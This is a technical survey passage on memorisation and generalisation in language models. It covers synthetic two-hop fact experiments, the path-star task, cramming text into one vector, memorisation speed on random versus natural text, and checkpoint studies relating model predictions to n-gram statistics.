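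### Separating general statistics from copied frequencies

None of these experiments measures how much of a falling loss comes from memorising chance patterns in the training set. Measuring this exactly requires knowing how the data was generated, so Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, built a small artificial language. It describes 1,000 entities in two separate groups of 500, and each entity has ten relations to others in its group. Some sentences state one fact, such as "Ann's mother is Beth". Others combine two facts without naming the entity that links them, such as "Ann's mother's teacher is Carol".

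The training set contained all 10,000 single facts and 10,000 two-hop sentences about the first group. The main test used two-hop questions about the second group. No two-hop sentence about that group had appeared in training, so a model could not rely on memorised answers and had to recall two facts and combine them. The test measured whether the answer was correct, but the training loss covered every token in the sentence, including many that no model could predict with certainty. For example, any of the ten relations of Ann's mother could follow "Ann's mother's".

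#### The three terms

Let p_train be the frequencies with which each token follows a given context in the training set. Let p_ref be the predictions of a reference model that knows the relevant facts but treats all entities alike, and considers all ten of an entity's relations equally likely. Zhang and Chen split the loss into

loss = H_train + R + Δ.

- H_train is the lowest possible training loss, the average entropy of p_train. Here it is 0.52 nats per token.
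- R is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence from p_ref to p_train. It is the loss that a model could save by copying the exact training frequencies instead of predicting like the reference model, and it is 0.17 nats per token.
- Δ is the trained model's loss minus the reference model's. It is zero if the model predicts like the reference model, and −R if it copies the training frequencies perfectly.

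Only Δ changes during training. The reference model has a loss of 0.69 nats per token, and perfect copying would lower it by a quarter. In Morris and colleagues' terms, that reduction is memorisation relative to this reference model. It comes to 2.03 nats for each two-hop sentence in the training set, from four sources:

| What the model can copy | Nats per two-hop sentence |
|---|---|
| Which relation follows the first entity | 0.12 |
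| Whether a sentence adds a second relation, in the first group | 0.19 |
| The same, in the second group | 0.35 |
| Which second relation follows | 1.37 |

The last source is the largest because the training set contains only a few of the possible sentences. For example, "Ann's mother's" might be followed once by "teacher", once by "employer", and never by the other eight relations. The reference model gives each relation a probability of 1/10. A model that memorises which two occurred can give each of them 1/2, saving ln 5 = 1.61 nats per sentence. This skew in the targets exists in the training set but would disappear in a larger sample. With twice as many two-hop sentences, the total saving fell from 2.03 to 1.24 nats per sentence.

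The 0.35 nats from the second group are more open to interpretation. No training sentence about that group has a second relation, so a model can learn that these sentences always end after one fact. The reference model does not distinguish between the two groups and gives a second relation a probability of one half, which adds ln 2 nats to its loss on each of 5,000 sentences. One could reasonably call the difference between the groups a general pattern. If the reference model accounted for this difference, R would be 1.60 instead of 2.03 nats.

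#### Replacing the targets

The gradient with respect to the model's scores is the predicted probabilities q minus the observed token y (1 for that token and 0 for the rest). It splits in a similar way:

q − y = (q − p_ref) + (p_ref − p_train) + (p_train − y).

The first term moves the model towards the reference predictions, and the second moves it towards the training frequencies. The third is noise from training on one particular token at a time, and it averages to zero over the training set.

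Zhang and Chen tested directly whether copying frequencies damages generalisation. At the three places in a sentence where the context doesn't settle the next token, they gave the model a whole probability distribution as its target instead of the observed token. Using p_train as the target removes the noise, and using p_ref also removes the pull towards the training frequencies. In a fourth version, the model trained only on the answers at the ends of sentences.

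They needed a special network for the test, because an ordinary eight-layer transformer answered at most 1.2 per cent of the questions about the second group. Their network runs the same layers twice and passes the intermediate entity, Beth in the example, from the first run to the second as a token. The results are averages over six training runs, each with 3,000 passes through the data:

| Training target | Highest accuracy on the second group | Accuracy at the end |
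|---|---|---|
| The observed next token | 78% | 49% |
| Training frequencies (p_train) | 93% | 73% |
| Reference predictions (p_ref) | 93% | 58% |
| Answers only | 99% | 99% |

Under ordinary next-token training, the network first learned to combine facts and then got worse at it. Removing the noise helped. Also removing the pull towards the training frequencies brought no further improvement, and accuracy still declined. The network can therefore lose its ability to generalise without any incentive to copy the training frequencies, so falling accuracy on new examples in other experiments does not prove that a model has switched to memorising.

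With the reference targets, one prediction accounted for the decline. When Zhang and Chen stopped training the network to predict the second relation ("teacher" after "Ann's mother's"), its final accuracy was 99 per cent. When they added only that prediction to answer-only training, final accuracy dropped to 37 per cent. The prediction lowered accuracy even though its target was a general statistic, equal probabilities for all ten relations. With the observed tokens as targets, however, removing this prediction raised final accuracy only to 61 per cent, so other predictions must also lower it.

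During the decline, the network could still answer every single-fact question about the second group, and it usually still identified the intermediate entity. It failed at the second step, which was to use that entity to find the answer. Zhang and Chen don't know why. Turning off weight decay, freezing the learning rate and changing a setting in the optimiser each helped some runs, but none prevented the decline. The comparison is also less clear with a different way of encoding positions, because even answer-only training then lost accuracy in four of six runs.

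### A cue that predicts every token but one

In the path-star task, the useful regularity isn't a frequency. A path-star graph has several separate paths of equal length leading out from a central point. In the original version of the task, the model reads a shuffled list of the links in a new graph and the name of the point at the end of one path. It must then write out the path from the centre to that point, and it succeeds if the path is correct. The problem can arise without any skew in the targets or the exposure.

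The task is easy to solve by starting at the end point, following the links back to the centre and reversing the result. But a next-token predictor must write the first step before the others. Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2026) explain how training goes wrong in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*. During training, the model sees the correct earlier steps, so it can predict each later step by looking up the current point in the list and copying the one after it. This works at every step except the first, because the centre has a link to every path.

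A model can have a low loss despite this failure. In a graph with ten paths of five steps each, guessing uniformly among the 50 outer points gives a loss of ln 50 = 3.91 nats per step. A model that guesses the first step and uses the cue for the other four has an average loss of (ln 10)/5 = 0.46 nats per step, which is 88 per cent lower. But when it has to write the path by itself, it picks the right one only a tenth of the time, and otherwise follows a wrong path to the end without error.

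Once the cue has removed the loss on the later steps, those steps produce no gradient that could help the model learn the first. The model must learn the first step in isolation, by discovering a whole chain of lookups from the end point back to the centre. Getting part of the chain right doesn't improve the guess, so the gradient is little help. If the training set is finite, the remaining way to lower the loss is to memorise the first step for each training graph, which doesn't help on a new one. A statistical shortcut can therefore leave memorisation as the easiest way to learn whatever the shortcut doesn't cover.

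Noroozizadeh and colleagues then changed the task so that the model had to store the graph in its weights. They used one fixed graph with up to 50,000 points, and trained the model on the graph's individual links and on the first steps of 75 per cent of the paths. The model then had to give the first step for the remaining paths with no list of links in the context, which required both memorising the links and combining them. Transformers reached accuracies of up to 100 per cent on the unseen paths, even without any training on the later steps.

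The model had learned similar vectors for points on the same path, so it could find the first step by choosing the neighbour of the centre whose vector best matched that of the end point. If its weights had held only a lookup table of links, it would have needed the same chain of lookups as before. Models with frozen token vectors couldn't learn this arrangement of vectors and failed at the task.

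The arrangement also appeared when the model trained only on individual links, with no paths to find. By memorising pairs of tokens, the model had gained information about pairs that never appeared together in training. On small graphs, a plain lookup table could form after two training steps, while the arrangement took about 100. The usual explanations, such as too little capacity for a lookup table or a preference for whichever solution is quickest to learn, don't fit these results. Noroozizadeh and colleagues trace the effect to the training dynamics of a simpler two-layer model, but leave open why it happens in transformers.

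## Is natural text easier or harder to recall exactly than random tokens?

A model that knows a language should have less to store when it memorises a passage in that language. Consistent with this, in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) found that a fixed space could hold about twice as many tokens of natural text as of random words. But in *Understanding Memorization in Large Language Models*, Álvarez Lucendo (2026) found that small networks can memorise random sequences sooner than natural text. These results are compatible because the first experiment measured how much fits into a limited space, while the second measured how quickly a network learns when it has space to spare.

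### How much text fits into one vector

A language model converts each token into a vector (a list of numbers) before processing it. Kuratov and colleagues placed one extra vector in front of a text and adjusted it by gradient descent until the model could predict the text. They trained a separate vector for each text and left the model's weights unchanged. The weights supplied general knowledge of the language, so the vector had to supply only what was specific to the text.

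They used three measures:

- Decoding capacity is the length of the longest text for which the model predicts more than 99 per cent of the tokens correctly.
- Token gain is how many more tokens the model predicts correctly with the vector than without it.
- Information gain is the model's total loss on the text without the vector minus its total loss with it, in bits. This resembles Morris and colleagues' measure of memorisation, with the unaided model as the reference.

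The largest model, Llama-3.1-8B, gave these results:

| | Books | Fan fiction | Random words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoding capacity (tokens) | 1,568 | 1,568 | 792 |
| Token gain | 1,094 | 1,072 | 623 |
| Information gain (bits) | 4,866 | 4,769 | 4,541 |

One vector held twice as many tokens of books as of random words, but only 7 per cent more bits. The uncertainty that the vector had to remove limited the length of text it could hold. If the model's total loss on a text was below a certain threshold, which differed between models, the vector could remove almost all of that loss. On longer texts, it removed about the same number of bits and left the rest. For example, a vector that can remove 4,800 bits can hold 1,600 tokens at 3 bits each, or 800 at 6 bits each.

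Familiarity with particular books doesn't explain the advantage of natural text. The fan fiction appeared online after October 2024, too late for the models to have trained on it, yet just as much of it fitted as of the books.

The older Pythia models follow the pattern less closely. With Pythia-1.4B, a vector held slightly more tokens of books than of random words (160 against 139) but fewer bits (793 against 1,108), and Kuratov and colleagues don't explain why. Their random text is also easier to predict than uniformly drawn tokens, because they picked whole words from a list of 100,000. Many words consist of several tokens, and the later ones are easier to guess.

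#### Why 99 per cent accuracy can be misleading

Kuratov and colleagues gave the model the correct earlier tokens at every step, a method called teacher forcing, so a mistake couldn't affect later predictions. *Progressive Cramming* (Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues, 2026) also let the model continue from its own output. On books cut to 1,568 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B was 99.96 per cent accurate with teacher forcing, or less than one mistake per text on average, but only 40 per cent accurate without it. The standard deviation of the accuracy without teacher forcing was 49 percentage points, so the model must have reproduced some texts almost perfectly and others hardly at all. In another set of runs, accuracy was 99.1 per cent with teacher forcing and 0.4 per cent without it. The first mistake was nearly always at the first or second token, and everything after it was wrong too.

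Tarasov and colleagues then lengthened each text one token at a time, stopping when they could no longer find a vector that reproduced all of it. Even under this stricter test, the vectors held 1,438 tokens on average, and the model could reproduce the texts without help. But they tested only books and fan fiction, not random words, so we don't know whether natural text keeps its two-to-one advantage here.

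A vector's capacity also depends on the model that reads it. Tarasov and colleagues cut Qwen3-8B down to its first few layers and briefly retrained it. A vector held 119 tokens when the model kept one layer, 625 when it kept eight, and 774 when it kept them all.

A vector that reproduces a text perfectly may still be useless for anything else. When Tarasov and colleagues put one before the original text, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy at choosing the right continuation from four options fell from 62 to 41 per cent, even though the model could still read the text. Blocking the vector's influence in the first few layers restored the accuracy but ruined the reproduction. This matters less for exact recall, which only requires the right tokens in the right order, than for compressing text that a model has to understand.

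### When networks memorise random sequences faster

Álvarez Lucendo's thesis measured memorisation speed instead of capacity. It builds on *For Better or for Worse, Transformers Seek Patterns for Memorization* (Panwar, Weiss and colleagues, 2025), which found that transformers memorise the parts of a mixed dataset in separate bursts and in a consistent order, with passages from Wikipedia before sequences of random digits.

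In Álvarez Lucendo's version, a small transformer learned 250 Wikipedia passages and 250 random sequences together. It saw the first 50 tokens of each sequence and had to reproduce the next 50 exactly. The network again memorised the Wikipedia passages first when the random sequences consisted of digits, but it memorised the random sequences first when they came from larger vocabularies of up to 10,000 tokens.

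Both of the thesis's networks had enough capacity to store the 250 random suffixes. With 10,000 possible tokens, the suffixes contain about 166,000 bits. The smaller network has 6 million weights, so at 3.6 bits per weight the suffixes would take up less than 1 per cent of its capacity.

Álvarez Lucendo argues that a network memorises a sequence quickly if a few prefix tokens are enough to identify it. Among 250 sequences of random digits, about 25 share each digit at any given position, so the network must combine several digits to tell the sequences apart. With 10,000 possible tokens, a single token is unique to its sequence about 98 per cent of the time. The digit sequences may also have been slower to memorise because the network used fixed token vectors from GPT-2, which probably represents the ten digits by similar vectors that are harder to distinguish.

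A more controlled experiment kept the amount of information constant. It used five datasets of 2,000 sequences, in which every prefix contained 240 bits and every suffix 350 bits. The prefixes ranged from 120 tokens with four possible values each to 24 tokens with 1,024 possible values each. The networks memorised a dataset faster when its prefix vocabulary was larger. Two tokens with 1,024 possible values identify a sequence as reliably as ten tokens with four, since there are 2²⁰ combinations either way.

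This is the thesis's clearest evidence that retrieval affects speed, because the network had to store the same number of bits in all five cases. But the prefixes with more distinctive tokens were also shorter, and either property could have helped.

A companion experiment is harder to interpret because the network had more to store in the slower case. Both datasets had about 998 bits of information in the whole sequence, but the one that took longer had 798 bits after the prefix, and the other had 497.

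### Datasets with built-in lookup rules

Álvarez Lucendo also built datasets in which the prefix is random and a fixed table generates the suffix. The table's entries are random, but the same inputs always give the same output. The datasets differ in which inputs determine the next token:

- Level 0: the previous token and the position in the sequence.
- Level 1: these two and a hint, which is a token at one fixed place in the prefix.
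- Level 2: the same as Level 1, except that the place of the hint changes with the position.

In an example with three prefixes of three tokens, each followed by a suffix of two tokens, the Level 1 hint is always the first token. The Level 2 hint is the first token when predicting position 4 and the second token when predicting position 5.

| Prefix | Suffix at Level 0 | Suffix at Level 1 | Suffix at Level 2 |
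|---|---|---|---|
| a b c | f g | f g | f g |
| a e c | f g | f g | f h |
| d b c | f g | h f | h f |
| Table entries needed | 2 | 4 | 5 |

At Level 0, all three suffixes are the same because all three prefixes end in c. At Level 1, the first token determines whether f or h follows c. At Level 2, the first two sequences share their first token and the f at position 4, but then continue differently because their second tokens differ. No single position in the prefix is enough for both predictions.

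The main experiment used 6,000 sequences with a vocabulary of 100 tokens, and two networks with 6 million and 24 million weights (not counting those that represent tokens). Both networks memorised Level 0 first, then Level 1, then Level 2. The larger network was much faster and finished all three within about 1,000 training steps. The order stayed the same for datasets of 500 to 24,000 sequences. More sequences made Levels 1 and 2 slower to learn, but hardly affected Level 0.

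#### Different levels also need different amounts of storage

Álvarez Lucendo attributes the order to how hard the hint is to find. But higher levels also give the network more to store, as the last row of the example shows. At Level 0, two sequences that share a token at the same position in the suffix are identical from then on. By a rough calculation, the 6,000 sequences use only about 700 table entries at Level 0, compared with 50,000 at Level 1 and more than 200,000 at Level 2 when the hints are at random places. The gap between Levels 0 and 1 may therefore come from the difference in how much the network has to store. This would also explain why adding sequences hardly slowed Level 0, since extra sequences add few new entries there.

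The gap between Levels 1 and 2 is better evidence for retrieval. In one version of Level 2, the hint is always the token two places back. This version needs about 50,000 entries by the same calculation, as many as Level 1, but the networks still took longer to learn it.

The networks learned every level in 100 to 200 steps when there were ten possible tokens, but took about 2,300 steps to learn Levels 1 and 2 when there were 10,000. This doesn't fit the retrieval account well, because a larger vocabulary should have sped up learning if distinctive prefix tokens were all that mattered. The amount to store explains the slowdown better. With ten tokens, the tables for Levels 1 and 2 have at most 5,000 entries, but with 10,000 tokens nearly every one of the 300,000 suffix tokens needs its own entry. In the 240-bit experiment, by contrast, only the prefix vocabulary changed.

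The thesis also introduces K-arity, the number of prefix tokens that a network must combine to determine the next token. At K = 1 one token is enough, while at K = 3 the network needs all three relevant tokens. Networks took longer to memorise datasets with higher K. In a one-layer network, the strongest attention to a relevant token fell from about 0.60 at K = 1 to 0.16 at K = 2, where the attention to all tokens sums to 1. These results fit the idea that combining tokens is hard, but the amount to be stored could again explain them. With V possible tokens, the table has V entries per position at K = 1 and V² at K = 2, although the number of sequences in the dataset limits how many entries are needed.

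#### No effect in natural text

Álvarez Lucendo could not isolate the effect in natural text. Networks memorised two sets of Wikipedia passages at nearly the same speed, even though only one set had a fixed position in the prefix where every passage had a different token. Translating the prefixes made little difference, and neither did adding a unique identifier to the translated prefixes. Networks also memorised 100 passages and nine paraphrases of each about as fast as 1,000 unrelated passages.

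Ordinary prefixes may already contain so many clues that one more doesn't help, or the account may not apply to natural text. Álvarez Lucendo accepts that the experiments can't distinguish between these explanations. But if the 50 tokens before a Wikipedia suffix already identify it in many ways, it is unclear why the network took longer to memorise the Wikipedia passages than the random sequences. The thesis doesn't measure how easy a natural prefix is to identify, so it explains the differences between random datasets better than it explains its main comparison.

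### An earlier finding about tokenisers

The way a tokeniser splits text can also change how easily a model memorises it. In *How BPE Affects Memorization in Transformers*, Kharitonov, Baroni and Hupkes (2021) trained networks to memorise random binary labels for 367,388 pairs of sentences. They split the same sentences using byte-pair encoding, with vocabularies of 611 to 18,336 tokens. The accuracy of a one-layer network on its training labels rose from about 87 per cent with the smallest vocabulary to more than 98 per cent with the largest, although the amount to store, one bit per label, did not change. Accuracy also rose when they kept the number of weights roughly constant.

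Uneven frequencies among the input tokens don't explain the result, although more merging makes token frequencies more uneven. Kharitonov and colleagues tested random strings in which all tokens remained equally common while the sequences became shorter, and larger vocabularies still made the labels easier to memorise.

Kharitonov and colleagues also enlarged the vocabulary without shortening the sequences, for example by replacing each occurrence of "cat" at random with "cat1" or "cat2". Accuracy first fell and improved only once the tokens had become rare enough to identify individual sequences. They conclude that larger vocabularies help mainly by making sequences shorter, which leaves attention with fewer tokens to combine.

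The random replacements made the sequences more distinctive but at first lowered accuracy, which is evidence against the idea that distinctive tokens alone speed up memorisation. However, the network also had to learn "cat1" and "cat2" separately, with half as many examples of each. A better test would keep the prefix length fixed and change only how many sequences share each token.

### Does lower entropy make text easier to memorise?

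Speicher and colleagues found that models memorise random strings faster when the strings have higher entropy, but studies of natural text often link lower entropy to better recall. In *Data Compressibility Quantifies LLM Memorization*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave pretrained models 100 tokens from their training data and compared the models' next 50 tokens with the original text. They measured the difference by edit distance, the smallest number of tokens to insert, delete or replace to make the two match.

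For individual passages, entropy and edit distance correlated at only about 0.6. Huang and colleagues then pooled all passages with the same edit distance and calculated the entropy of the token frequencies in each pool. The correlation rose to 0.945 for OLMo-2-7B and 0.972 for OLMo-1B. The passages the models reproduced most accurately came from the pools with the lowest entropy.

The correlation doesn't show that low entropy makes text easier to memorise, because it was just as strong, at 0.965, on test questions that OLMo-2-7B had not seen in training. A model can continue a repetitive table correctly without having memorised it, so the correlation may largely measure how predictable the text is. Close matches were also rare, so the small-sample bias mentioned earlier lowers the entropy of their pools.

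The direction of the relationship also depends on the measure of entropy. A pool with more distinct tokens can have a higher entropy, so Huang and colleagues divided each pool's entropy by the maximum possible for its number of distinct tokens. The correlation then became negative, at −0.906. But the reported numbers don't fit together well. The perfectly reproduced passages contained about 1,000 distinct tokens, so their entropy could be at most about 10 bits. The first trend line puts it at about 4 bits, or 0.4 of the maximum, while the second puts it at 0.96 of the maximum.

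The choice of memorisation measure can also reverse the apparent effect of rare words. *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels* (2026) finds that the sequences models fail to memorise tend to contain rarer tokens, with exceptions in both directions. By contrast, Morris and colleagues found that a network trained on more text than it could hold memorised documents with the rarest words the most. Of the 20 most memorised sequences, 17 contained text in languages such as Japanese, Chinese and Hebrew, although the training data was mainly English.

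Memorising a rare token saves more bits than memorising a predictable one, so Morris and colleagues' measure favours passages with surprising tokens. Edit distance counts every correct token equally, so it favours passages with many tokens the model could have guessed.

### How much pretraining could explain

Pretraining reduces how much a model has to store to recall natural text exactly. At about 3 bits per token, roughly what the vector experiment suggests for books, a pretrained model has about 150 bits left to memorise in 50 tokens of natural text. Fifty tokens drawn uniformly from a set of 10,000 contain 664 bits. A network with no training on either source assigns roughly equal probability to all 50,257 tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary, so both sequences start with a loss of about 780 bits. Álvarez Lucendo's networks were close to this untrained state because they started from random weights,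 apart from GPT-2's token and position vectors, and 250 passages are far too few to learn English from.

The lack of pretraining can explain why natural text lost most of its storage advantage in the thesis, but not why it was learned more slowly than random tokens. Exact matching might contribute, since one wrong word makes the whole suffix count as a failure, though the random suffixes had to pass the same test. The size of the random vocabulary clearly matters, since changing it reversed which kind of text was learned faster. This effect could come from more distinctive prefixes, GPT-2's token vectors or both.

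Even with pretraining, the amount left to learn doesn't determine which passages a model memorises. *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2026) examines pretrained models trained further on a smaller dataset. On code, mathematical web pages, general web text and books, the loss on between 39 and 78 per cent of the memorised sequences fell faster than on other sequences with a similar starting loss. The exception was chatbot conversations, where the largest group of memorised sequences had a moderate drop in loss. Starting loss measures how much the model still has to learn about a sequence, so something else must affect how quickly the model learns it.

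Researchers could measure the effect of pretraining directly by repeating Álvarez Lucendo's mixed experiment with a pretrained network and with the same network started from random weights. If pretraining is what matters, the pretrained network should memorise the Wikipedia passages first even when the random sequences use a vocabulary of 10,000 tokens.

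## What training checkpoints and internal circuits show

The experiments above used small networks or specially built data. To see whether ordinary language models behave the same way, researchers examine checkpoints, which are copies of a model's weights saved at intervals during training. Much of this work is correlational, comparing a model's predictions or internal activity with the statistics of the text. Correlations can show the order in which a model comes to match those statistics, but they don't prove that a model resembling an n-gram table computes one. Some studies also intervene by changing the text, the vocabulary or the network itself.

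### The same phases in three architectures

Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, analysed 1,418 checkpoints. They produced 1,314 of these themselves, saving 73 from each of 18 training runs, six each for transformers, Mamba and RWKV. Mamba and RWKV carry a running summary of the text forward instead of using attention to look back at earlier tokens. These 18 networks had 130 to 169 million weights and trained on about two billion tokens of web text. The other checkpoints came from existing transformers, the largest with 12 billion weights.

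At each checkpoint, Michaelov and colleagues recorded the log-probability that the model gave to the correct next word at about 78,000 places in English sentences. None of the sentences appeared in any model's training data. They compared the results with three cues:

- the word's unigram probability in the training corpus,
- its n-gram probability given the previous one to four words, falling back on shorter runs when the longer ones never occur in the corpus,
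- its semantic similarity to the context, or how closely its vector matches the average vector of the surrounding words, using word vectors from a separate program.

The models' log-probabilities first resembled those of the unigram table, then the bigram table, and so on up to runs of five words. As the correlation with longer runs rose, the correlation with shorter ones fell, and it fell further in larger models.

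The order was the same in all three architectures. From step 80 of 4,000, the newly trained models' log-probabilities correlated at 0.93 or more, even between architectures. This limits what the theory of plateaus can explain, because Varre and colleagues' proof concerns attention heads that are switched off at the simpler solutions, and Mamba and RWKV have no such heads. The order in real text needs a more general explanation, such as the larger gradients for common tokens.

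#### What the 98 per cent measures

Michaelov and colleagues then fitted a formula to each checkpoint:

log p(model) ≈ a + b₁ log p(unigram) + b₂ log p(5-gram) + b₃ × similarity.

The formula accounts for up to 98 per cent of the variance (R²) in the log-probabilities that a given checkpoint assigns to the 78,000 words. This figure is not a share of the loss or of the model's correct predictions, and it doesn't cover the probabilities the model gave to the other words that could have come next.

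It also describes an early stage of training when word frequency had the most influence, with R² peaking between 0.86 and 0.98 depending on the model. A checkpoint that output only the unigram table would have an R² of 1, but its loss would be no lower than the unigram floor. R² fell as the models improved, most of all in the largest Pythia models. After the first 32 steps (128 in the smallest model and 64 in the next smallest), it never dropped below 0.5 again. Michaelov and colleagues take the fall in the largest models as a sign that those models had learned more complex cues.

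The fitted weights changed in three phases. At first the weight on unigram probability rose sharply from near zero and the weight on similarity also rose, while the weight on 5-gram probability stayed flat or fell slightly below zero. Then the unigram weight fell while the 5-gram weight rose. Finally both settled. The larger Pythia models generally reached each phase in fewer steps, but the larger GPT-2 models took more. The amount of training text didn't explain the timing any better than the number of steps did.

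The unigram weight stayed above zero to the end, so the models gave common words more probability than the 5-gram table alone gives them. Michaelov and colleagues describe this as overweighting frequency. It could also be sensible, because a 5-gram probability calculated from a handful of occurrences is unreliable, and a good predictor would correct it using the word's overall frequency.

The results hardly changed when Michaelov and colleagues counted n-grams in a corpus that the model had not trained on. The cues are therefore properties of English web text in general rather than of one training set, and a model that relied on them would be generalising by Morris and colleagues' definition.

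All this evidence is correlational. Even a perfect predictor of English would give common words higher probabilities on average, and it would agree with a 5-gram table wherever the last four words determine the next one. The early phase of training is stronger evidence, because the models then matched the unigram table closely without using context that a better predictor would have used.

### Testing models on text without longer patterns

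Belrose and colleagues had earlier used a more direct method, changing the model's input text. They calculated unigram and bigram frequencies from the training data of the Pythia models and generated sequences of 2,049 tokens from each set of frequencies. In the unigram text, tokens have their usual frequencies but appear in random order. In the bigram text, each token depends only on the one before it. No predictor can average below 2.89 bits per byte on the unigram text or 2.04 on the bigram text, so anything else the model has learned about English can only raise its loss.

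The models' loss on both kinds of text fell to a low point between steps 64 and 256, reaching it first on the unigram text. The loss then rose until about step 1,000, even as the models improved on real text, because a model that has learned to expect sentences does worse on jumbled words.

After that the loss fell again. Belrose and colleagues suggest that the models had learned to work out the statistics from the context, and the losses at different positions in the sequence fit this explanation. Early in the training of the 12-billion-weight model, the loss was about the same throughout the sequence. Later it was lower towards the end, where the model had more preceding text to learn from. This gap appeared to some extent by step 1,000 on the unigram text, but only after step 8,000 on the bigram text. The first low point therefore seems to come from frequencies stored in the weights, and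 the second fall from something like the tallies in the Markov chain experiments. In smaller models, the loss later rose again.

Belrose and colleagues controlled the text, so they could show that early checkpoints do well when only short-range statistics are available. They didn't alter anything inside the models, so the experiment doesn't identify which weights hold the frequencies. It also covers only half of their proposed test. A model that relies on simple statistics should keep working when other patterns disappear and change its answer when the simple statistics change. They ran the second check only on images, giving pictures from one class the average colours and correlations of another. Early in training, some networks classified more than 40 per cent of the altered pictures as the new class.

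### Matching each prediction to a rule

In *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*, Nguyen asked how often a simple count from the training data would pick the same next token as the model. The counts are based on 378 distinct rules, which use up to seven previous tokens and can keep each one, drop it or replace it with a wildcard. After "the tired dog", for example, one rule counts what followed exactly those words in training, and another counts what followed "the", any word, and then "dog".

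For a transformer with 160 million weights trained on TinyStories, the closest rule chose the same top token as the model 78 per cent of the time, or 79 per cent with a different way of measuring closeness. On Wikipedia the figure was 68 per cent. But Nguyen selected the closest rule for each prediction after seeing what the model had predicted. The table shows the agreement on TinyStories with less freedom to choose:

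| Rules available, using up to seven tokens | Agreement with the model's top choice |
|---|---|
| One fixed rule: use the longest run of recent tokens found in training | 56.7% |
| Best of the rules that keep only the most recent tokens | 65.6% |
| Best of the rules that keep or drop each token | 71.1% |
| Best of all 378 rules | 78.0% |

Part of the gain comes from richer rules and part from picking whichever rule fits, and the results don't separate the two. Nguyen calls the rules a description of the model's predictions, not an explanation. An explanation would require knowing in advance which rule the model will follow.

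Nguyen found a partial way to predict when a rule will match the model, by training it five times on the same stories in different orders. When the five versions agreed closely on the next token, a rule usually matched them well, even if the exact context was rare in training, but no rule fitted well when they disagreed.

As training went on, the models moved away from rules that use up to four tokens but kept getting closer to those that use six or seven. Michaelov and colleagues found the same order with a different method.

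#### A sign that memorisation has begun

Nguyen also trained a larger model, with 1.4 billion weights, until it overfitted, meaning that its loss on the training stories kept falling while its loss on new stories rose. When the model could see only the last two to seven tokens, its loss eventually rose on both sets of stories, even though its loss on complete training stories was still falling. Nguyen therefore proposes measuring the loss on short fragments of the training text during training and stopping when it starts to rise, which requires no held-out data.

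Nguyen interprets the rise as a sign that memorising whole contexts uses up capacity the model needs for general statistics. The model's size makes this doubtful. TinyStories has 480 million tokens, and the 160-million-weight model has a loss of about 1.11 nats (1.6 bits) per token on new stories, so storing everything that general knowledge leaves unpredictable would take roughly 770 million bits. At 3.6 bits per weight, the larger model could hold about 5 billion bits. It may instead have learned to be confident whenever it seems to recognise a story, and a short fragment can easily match the wrong one. Nguyen's test would still work then, but the rise wouldn't mean the model was full.

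### What an average loss hides

These studies examine predictions word by word. Researchers usually track training by the average loss, which doesn't show which words the model improves on or when.

#### Which words improve

A word that makes up 5 per cent of a text has 5,000 times as much influence on the average loss as one that makes up 0.001 per cent. In Kim's vocabulary study, the 2,500 most common words accounted for nearly three quarters of the total loss, roughly in line with their share of the text. The average loss can therefore fall while a model gets much worse at rare words, as happened when Kim enlarged the vocabulary.

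More than 95 per cent of the 2,500 common words were already single tokens in the smallest vocabulary, so enlarging it added mostly rare tokens. Loss fell by only about 0.1 nats on the common words but rose by 2.2 nats on the rarest. The rise on rare words was 1.6 nats with three times as much training data and 3.1 nats with a model about five times as large, though rare-word loss started from a lower level in both cases.

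This was an intervention, because Kim changed the vocabulary and kept the training text and method the same. But a larger vocabulary changes the token frequencies, the sequence lengths and the number of weights together, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the frequencies. Kim also kept the number of weights almost constant in another comparison by making the layers of the 49,000-token model narrower. Its loss was 3.56 nats, against 3.18 for the 24,000-token model. That result mainly shows that narrower layers raise the loss.

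Larger models trained on the same data also improve mostly on common words. On the 2,500 most common words of a large web corpus, the Pythia model with 1 billion weights had a loss of 3.01 nats, and the one with 7 billion had a loss of 2.55. On the 10,000 rarest words in the same list, the loss fell only from 4.99 to 4.93. Kim found the same pattern in a newer family, OLMo-2. The drop in average loss therefore overstates how much the larger model improved on rare words.

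#### When each token improves

The training curves of language models tend to be smooth and rarely show the plateaus seen in the Markov chain experiments. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, explain this by following individual tokens. They trained a model with 1.5 billion weights on 300 billion tokens and recorded its loss on each token of a fixed validation set at successive checkpoints. They treated each occurrence as a separate token, so two uses of "for" count separately.

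The loss on a typical token stayed on one level, dropped over a fairly short period and then stayed on a lower level. To locate the drop, they fitted an S-shaped curve,

loss at step t ≈ final level + drop × [1 − σ(λ(t − τ))],

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) rises from 0 to 1. The learning time τ marks the middle of the drop, and λ measures how abrupt it is. The median drop was 0.8 nats, which means that the model's probability for the correct token rose by a factor of about 2.3.

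The average curve is the sum of these steps. If all the drops have a similar shape, how fast the average loss falls at any moment depends on how many tokens have learning times near it. Many tokens had early learning times and progressively fewer had late ones, roughly following a power law. Adding up identical drops at the measured times nearly reproduced the rate at which the real loss fell. The same method worked when Wang, Yang and colleagues varied the amount of data or the model size instead of the training step.

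Fitting an S-shaped curve gives a midpoint for almost any falling loss, so a good fit is weak evidence that learning is abrupt. The raw curves are more convincing. In three training runs with different random starting weights, the loss on the plotted example tokens dropped at similar times, so the timing seems to depend more on the text than on chance.

Three properties of the text went with late learning:

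- The token is rare in the corpus.
- The model needs a long context to predict it. Wang, Yang and colleagues measured the shortest context that recovers 90 per cent of the model's full performance on the token.
- It comes from specialised text. Tokens in books, papers and general web pages had the earliest learning times on average, and those in code had the latest.

These are only correlations. Common words are often predictable from a short context, so the separate comparisons can't show whether frequency or context length matters more.

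Wang, Yang and colleagues also estimated learning times with a small model, picked out training samples in which many tokens improved between steps 2,000 and 3,800, and showed those samples more often from step 2,000 onwards. The validation loss fell 11 per cent faster than with the original mixture. Learning times can therefore guide the choice of training data, but the experiment did not vary word frequency while holding the rest constant, so it doesn't show that frequency determines when a model learns a token.

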